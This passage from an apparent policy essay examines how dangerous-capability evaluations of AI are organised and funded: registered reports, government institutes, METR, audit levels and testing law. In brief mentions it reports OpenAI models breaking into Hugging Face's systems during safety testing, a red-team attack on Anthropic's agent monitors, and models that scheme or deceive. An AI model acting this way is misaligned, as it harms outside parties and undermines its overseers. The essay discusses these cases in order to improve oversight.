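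Registered reports don't help in the second row, because someone who never gives up always publishes the paper eventually. They help again in the last row, which is probably the realistic one, since a finished evaluation, unlike a plan, needs results for new models at each deadline.

All of this assumes that accepted plans become papers. In the 2021 workshop, at most three in ten became papers in the proceedings. If teams spent the full 800 hours and only 40% of them published, each paper would again take 4,000 hours, though most teams that quit would presumably do so before spending that long. The calculation also assumes that quick benchmarks stay with ordinary review. If teams could register a 50-hour plan for a quick benchmark, a quick paper would take 400 hours and the ratio would be four again, so reviewers would have to turn down plans that are easy but trivial.

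### What a plan could look like

A registered report for a dangerous capability evaluation would have to fix the choices that most affect the verdict, while leaving the testers free to get the most out of the model. For a test with 300 private questions, it might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the team commits to |
|---|---|
| Threshold | 40% correct, with an argument linking that score to a specific threat |
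| Verdict | "Above" at 46% or more, "below" at 34% or less, "inconclusive" in between |
| Model | The strongest model that a named developer offers on the day testing starts |
| Elicitation | At least 200 hours by experienced people, on separate practice questions |
| When to stop | After three new methods in a row each add less than two points on the practice questions |
| Refusals | No "below" verdict if the model refuses more than 5% of questions |
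| Sealed test | A published code that fixes the 300 questions, which the team uses once |
| Changes | A dated list, with reasons, saying whether anyone had seen the scores |

The numbers are illustrative. The gap around the threshold comes from the margin of error, which is about 5.5 points for a score near 40% on 300 questions. Without that gap, the team would have to call a model safe at 39% and dangerous at 41%, even though the test can't distinguish those scores.

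The threshold might be the most valuable entry in the table. Nobody had agreed on what score on the Virology Capabilities Test would be dangerous before models started beating virologists, and people who see the score first can always find reasons to move the threshold. Stage-one reviewers would debate the threshold before anyone knew whether the model had reached it. Separating practice questions from a sealed test follows Hofman and colleagues' two steps. The team can try any method on the practice questions, then register its chosen method and run it once on the sealed test.

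A journal may already be willing to consider such a plan. Research Information's *Nature expands Registered Reports to all research disciplines* reports that *Nature* now takes registered reports in every field it covers, including comparisons of methods and large-scale data collection. William Brady, who led the journal's first completed registered report, said the promise of publication gave the team the confidence to invest in an eight-week experiment with 2,000 social media users. But *Nature* rejects most submissions, so the 25% in the example would be very optimistic there.

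### Objections

One of *Alignment*'s founders gave a personal view that registered reports are probably a low priority for that journal, because the format has drawbacks and theoretical work seems less prone to publication bias than experimental psychology. The founder compared the idea to "pre-registering numerical math papers". This is a fair point about the journal's subject, but it doesn't apply to uplift studies, which are experiments on people. It partly applies to benchmarks, since their makers can publish regardless of whether models score high or low, but they can still choose the prompt or model that gives the better story.

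Elicitation is a harder problem because it is exploratory, and nobody can list the prompts that will work before trying them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) makes a related argument about experiments with people, recommending a rich dataset with measurements at many points and notes on how participants used the AI. Hong and colleagues' results give this some support. People with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 steps that the researchers tracked, but the all-or-nothing main measure missed this. Still, a team can register a list of steps as easily as a single outcome, and it can register the amount of effort and a stopping rule without registering prompts.

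A registered plan matters much more for a claim that a model can't do something than for a claim that it can. One verified success is strong evidence of a capability even if the testers found it by accident, and they should report it and label it exploratory. When testers report that a model can't do something, a reader needs to know how hard they tried and when they decided to stop.

Models will also change between the two stages. In the 2021 workshop, authors had 190 days from the decision on their proposal to the deadline for results. OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in about seven months of 2026. A plan that names one model could be out of date before testing starts, so the table above gives a rule for choosing the model instead. Hong and colleagues similarly gave participants each new release from the three companies. The drawback is that the trial's result can't be attributed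 to any one model.

The delay the format adds depends almost entirely on the first review. The 2021 workshop made its decisions 33 days after the proposal deadline, which is a tolerable wait before a project that takes a year. If the first review took 141 days, as at NeurIPS 2026, many teams would reasonably start without it. The second review needn't delay readers, because the authors can post a preprint in the meantime. A tester who gets a model a few days before release can use the format only if reviewers have already approved a standing plan that the tester applies to each new model. That might work well for safety, but the tester would probably get only one paper from it.

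The most serious objection is that guaranteed publication could reward weak tests that find nothing. A team that barely tried to elicit a capability would still get its paper published, and a company could cite it as proof of safety. Even well-run studies have this problem. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image to a model, and in the computer-based study, models working alone often beat the novices they were meant to help. Neither study shows what a skilled and determined user could do.

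Stage-one reviewers can guard against this by refusing plans that couldn't detect a real danger. The *STREAM (ChemBio)* reporting standard already asks researchers to state what size of effect their uplift study has enough power to detect. A journal could require that number before accepting the plan. It could also require a third group, made up of skilled AI users, so that readers can tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or weak users. Both requirements would make the study more expensive, and some teams would then not run it.

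No journal should promise to publish a dangerous result in full. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts, which assessed the risks of publishing and authorised the paper. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on that board. A registered report would need a similar check, but the journal and the authors could agree at stage one on what they would withhold and who would decide. That would prevent anyone from using the hazard as an excuse to withhold an embarrassing score.

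## Can dedicated institutions supply what academia does not?

Registered reports would make careful evaluations less risky for academics, but they would still have to turn the work into a paper. A government, non-profit or company can instead hire people to test models full time, and keep them on even if their results never appear in a journal. Several organisations already do this, though they differ greatly in funding, access and how much they can publish.

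### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, says it has over 100 technical staff and priority access to top models. It tests leading systems before their release. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

The institute publishes some of what it learns. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a public report on AI capability trends, based on two years of tests in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology. A trends report can show how fast models are improving without revealing test questions. In July 2026, the institute also warned that cheap tests can understate what a model could do in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative evaluations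 may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A government institute can afford such tests far more easily than a doctoral student.

The American equivalent started as the AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

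CAISI, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), seemed to be growing in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it models with reduced safeguards or none. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on new terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

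By November the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. One director had lasted a few days, and the next had resigned after a few months. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

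CAISSI still publishes guidance. In late November it released a draft on how to run uplift studies, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 22. But the public can't learn from guidance what the centre found when it tested a particular model.

### Non-profits, contractors and developers

METR is funded mostly by donations. It says it has never accepted money from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses a large amount of free model access from the companies. The UK AI Security Institute also funds METR, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice.

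METR's access depends on what each company agrees to. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' step-by-step reasoning and examine private evidence about whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which of their secrets appeared in the public report, but METR says they had no editorial control. These terms were better than those for METR's earlier review of an Anthropic document, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

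Inside METR, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which also cover matters such as funding and policy work. Companies are more likely to share a model with people who can keep quiet about it, but a colleague who doesn't know about a project can't point out a mistake in it.

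SecureBio is also a non-profit, but it has closer financial ties to the industry, which funded its virology test and pays to license later ones.

Some evaluators are businesses, such as EquiStamp and Scale AI, which builds tests for companies and governments. Apollo Research, another third-party evaluator, works on advanced models.

Developers' own teams have the best access to the models and the clearest conflict of interest. They usually test for dangerous capabilities first and, if a model crosses a threshold, then test whether its safeguards work. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, sees three uses for outsiders: checking a company's tests, testing the same claims by different methods, and supplying skills or staff that the company lacks. It adds that few organisations can do this rigorously and securely. Its members have an interest in keeping outside testing optional,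 but the shortage of qualified organisations looks real.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Access to models | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Priority access, often before release | Trends, research and guidance |
| CAISSI | American government | Before release, often with fewer safeguards | Guidance, but no recent test reports |
| METR | Mostly donors | Varies by agreement | Research, reviews and risk reports |
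| SecureBio | Funders and licence fees | Before release for some OpenAI models | Test reports, but few questions |
| Scale AI | Public and private clients | About 30 leading models for one recent test | Overall results |
| Developers' own teams | The developer | Full | Selected results in system cards |

### What replaces a publication?

Staff at these organisations are paid whether or not a journal accepts their work. On its *Careers* page, METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs and tells applicants that companies and governments use its research. Such a salary is close to the fixed wage that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for work that is hard to measure. An employer can also ask someone to spend a month correcting an old answer key, which would add almost nothing to an academic's publication list.

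Moving a researcher from a university to METR solves the problem of academic credit, but METR then has to compete on pay with AI companies such as OpenAI. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that hiring was the main limit on METR's research, and that fundraising limited hiring to some extent because AI companies' pay was rising so fast.

Contracts and official use provide another kind of reward. A government that needs a chemistry test can commission one, even if no academic finds the subject exciting. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how this produced DualChem, 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

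Scale tested about 30 models on DualChem. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. These figures would be easier to interpret next to a chemist's score. Models usually answered even when they identified a question's potential harmful uses, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. DualChem therefore provides evidence about safeguards as well as capability.

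DualChem improves coverage where academic rewards might not. The government chose chemistry, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had identified as getting less attention than biology. Scale also keeps the questions private, which would be a problem for a submission to the NeurIPS evaluations track. NIST takes a similar approach with a separate testing platform, which grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

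But dedicated institutions aren't necessarily faster than academics at building a new test. Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025 and released DualChem, the partnership's first benchmark, 20 months later.

### Who should build which test?

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues compare four ways to get an evaluation built. The examples in the last column are more recent or come from other sources.

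| Who builds it | Advantages | Disadvantages | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Security, classified information, independence from companies | Expensive, and doesn't help other evaluators develop | The American government's classified cyber benchmark |
| A government institute with contractors | Specialist skills, classified information, easier oversight | Expensive, and takes coordination | DualChem |
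| A third party with outside funding | More evaluators, replication, freedom to experiment | Less oversight and public accountability | METR's time-horizon study |
| The AI company | Expertise at a lower cost | Conflict of interest, less oversight | OpenAI's test with unpublished biology results |

To choose between them, Thurnherr and colleagues say they use nine criteria but number only eight. Four concern the risk: the subject knowledge required, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency, and whether the builder has a good reason to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: access to models, cost, technical skill, and how easily someone else can verify that the test works.

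They first ask who can build the test. Among those people, they look for the quickest one who is independent enough for the risk. A builder with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable if a public body would notice a bad test.

One example is a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. The table lists it beside a test of the length of software tasks a model can complete, which needs no sensitive information.

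| Criterion | Biological weapon instructions | Long software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Rare, and partly inside government | Common among software engineers |
| Sensitive information | Possibly classified | None |
| Urgency | High if no good test exists | Lower, because tests already exist |
| Reason to prevent the harm | Crucial, because the public would bear the cost | Still important, but the link to harm is less direct |
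| Access to models | Extensive | Ordinary access is enough to build it |
| Cost | High | High for long tasks, because skilled people must do them for comparison |
| Technical skill | High | High |
| Ease of verification | Hard for most outsiders | Fairly easy, because outsiders can repeat it |
| Best builder | A government institute | A non-profit or university with a grant |

Thurnherr and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the weapons test. The conclusion about software tasks follows from applying their criteria to the kind of work METR does, and METR built a test of software tasks without a government leading it.

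They do not put all of biology in the first column. Many useful biology tests, such as those on laboratory troubleshooting, need no security clearance. For uplift studies that use unclassified information, they recommend that governments fund several third parties and perhaps require companies to build tests too.

Their assumption that such a study would be fairly cheap now looks doubtful. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial offered 153 novices up to 39 four-hour sessions each, or up to 23,868 hours of participants' time, before counting staff or materials. The cost alone would prevent most academics from leading a study like this without a large grant.

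### Common methods and deeper audits

If many organisations run evaluations, their results need to be comparable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union. The network met in Seoul alongside ICML in 2026 and completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

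The guidance covers tests that a computer can mark. Someone who wants to assess a model's potential for cyber misuse, for example, would:

1. write down the purpose of the test and define the ability to be measured;
2. choose an existing benchmark, read some of its questions and check that top models don't all get nearly full marks;
3. elicit the model's best performance, recording every change to the prompts and its effect;
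4. compare the automatic marks with human marks on a sample of answers.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also warns that automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the same problem in jobs, and moving evaluation out of academia doesn't remove it.

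The guidance should improve routine testing, but it doesn't cover building new evaluations, interpreting results, uplift studies or expert assessments, and it refers readers elsewhere for most of what they need on agentic tests. Some of these are among the hardest parts of dangerous capability evaluation. CAISSI's draft on uplift studies may fill one gap, and the network plans to work on agentic capabilities next.

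Another new organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), wants outsiders to audit companies as well as models. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, founded it. With colleagues from 27 other institutions, including Apollo Research, Brundage proposed four levels of assurance, which *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarises:

| Level | Time | Access |
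|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks | Limited private information |
| 2 | Months | More internal information, including staff interviews |
| 3 | Years | Nearly all internal information |
| 4 | Continuous, over years | Everything, in order to detect possible deception |

The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how dangerous a model is. Under the proposal, leading developers would get level 1 audits immediately and level 2 audits within a year. At level 2, auditors might discover that a company had published only its most flattering results, which nobody could learn from a benchmark score.

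Some current work resembles the lower end of this scale. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. The exercise lasted about as long as a level 1 audit but covered only part of one company's defences.

AVERI doesn't plan to do the audits itself, so someone else has to. METR wanted to help with auditing but put developing the science first, as *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* explains. If all companies asked for level 2 audits tomorrow, there probably wouldn't be enough qualified people to do them.

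### Access, money and politics

Third-party evaluators get early access mostly because developers choose to give it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". Testers often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit, so even a well-funded team may be unable to run its full test.

METR's terms for the Frontier Risk Report show that outsiders can negotiate real access without giving up editorial control. But METR is famous, and companies gain credibility from its approval. A new evaluator has less to offer in return for access. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments negotiate access on behalf of third parties, which would help most with companies that want a good relationship with the government.

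Access just before release may also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do harm earlier, during training or internal tests. Axios reports one such case, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during safety testing. Testing earlier would require companies to share unfinished models, which are among their most valuable secrets.

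Evaluators also need money, and one that depends on repeat business has a reason to judge its clients leniently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) devotes an appendix to the risks of letting audited companies pay their auditors. METR used to be open to some donations from company employees, but has responded to this conflict of interest by refusing donations from employees of the leading AI companies. It still receives free model access, which has value, so some conflict remains, but losing free tokens would hurt METR less than losing its income.

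Public funding protects evaluators from pressure by clients but exposes them to political pressure. Thurnherr and colleagues list independence from AI companies as an advantage of government institutes. Critics of CAISI's new arrangement fear that the White House could soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Both could happen, and a well-funded centre that can't publish unfavourable findings would do little for public trust. The best protection is probably to have several evaluators with different funders, so that no single government or company can silence all of them.

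### Secrecy and dramatic results

Outsiders may learn little from the American government's new cyber tests. Under a June 2026 executive order, officials use a classified benchmark to decide which models are especially capable, then ask the participating developers for up to 30 days of early access. The director of the National Security Agency can both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no independent party could catch an error.

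The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it later refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them.

There are good reasons to classify test questions about cyberattacks, but they don't justify hiding who runs the process or how developers can challenge a result. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres check the standards, which would provide a kind of peer review without publication. These centres have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money.

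In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht raises a different worry, that evaluators benefit from frightening results. A headline about a model that schemes 1% of the time is almost as useful to them as one about a model that schemes half the time. Developers can gain too, because a dangerous model sounds powerful. Leicht also points out that the same donors often fund both evaluators and the groups that lobby for more evaluation, which opponents can easily criticize.

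Evaluators who need donations or press coverage have an incentive to run dangerous capability evaluations, since those are the tests most likely to alarm people. This should increase the number of such evaluations but may reduce their quality, because these evaluators also have a reason to make results look dramatic, much as academics have a reason to make tests look novel. One remedy is to agree in advance to run the same test on every major model and publish every result, including unremarkable ones. SecureBio's repeated virology scores come close to this.

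### Does the law create demand?

A legal duty to test would give evaluators steadier work than companies' voluntary cooperation does. The American executive order doesn't create a federal duty, because developers choose whether to take part.

The European Union goes further in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. Roughly, internal validity means that a test supports its conclusion, and external validity means that the conclusion holds outside the test. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its requirements could raise the quality of evaluations, and they give developers a reason to pay for expertise. They also create demand for expertise from the regulator, which has to understand the evaluations it reads. METR's contract with the European AI Office is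 an example.

Demand for testing doesn't automatically become demand for new or independent tests, because a company could meet much of it with its own staff and old benchmarks. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest stronger measures, such as requiring companies to preregister certain internal safety evaluations or to report in full to public bodies. They also think clear guidelines could encourage private investment if governments present them as a first step towards mandatory tests. But guidelines that are too specific might stop evaluators from trying anything else.

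A duty to test also has little effect if nobody has to act on the result. Leicht argues that people learn to ignore evaluations when alarming findings repeatedly have no consequences, and wants each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation about release. Such recommendations would help a regulator, but many evaluators would be reluctant to make them, since a virologist, for example, can judge how well a model troubleshoots experiments without knowing whether a company should release it.

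### What universities still do best

Dedicated institutions can't easily replace academic criticism. An academic with a permanent post doesn't need a developer's permission to say that a famous benchmark is flawed, and can spend a year on a method that no client has ordered. University teams have also built good evaluations, including Cybench and CyberGym.

Critics need some protection, though. At a 2024 workshop, speakers from universities, companies and civil society called for legal safe harbours to protect researchers who test AI systems in good faith. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy also reports that Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said he had no standard procedure for reporting flaws in AI models like the one for ordinary software. A doctoral student who finds a serious problem may therefore not know whom to tell, or whether telling them is legally safe.

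Universities also train the people institutes want to hire. METR's main constraint was finding excellent researchers and engineers, and the UK institute advertises that its senior staff include people from the University of Oxford. If academic rewards steer students away from evaluation, institutes will have fewer experienced candidates, so working outside academia doesn't completely avoid the problem.

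Grants are the simplest link between dedicated institutions and academia. The UK's AI Security Institute says it has put more than £15 million into them. One programme offered £5 million in awards of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for at least 25 projects, and the largest awards would cover roughly the cost of a benchmark like WMDP. But the academic who leads a funded project still needs something to show a hiring committee.

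Joint posts could help with that. A virologist might spend two days a week writing private questions for an institute and the rest of the week at a university, publishing the methods but not the questions. The institute could describe the private work in a reference letter to the hiring committee.

Some of the necessary infrastructure already exists. The Federation of American Scientists recommends research centres including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which have both university ties and secure facilities. Their experience is mainly in computing and security, so a biology department that wanted a similar arrangement would probably need a different partner.
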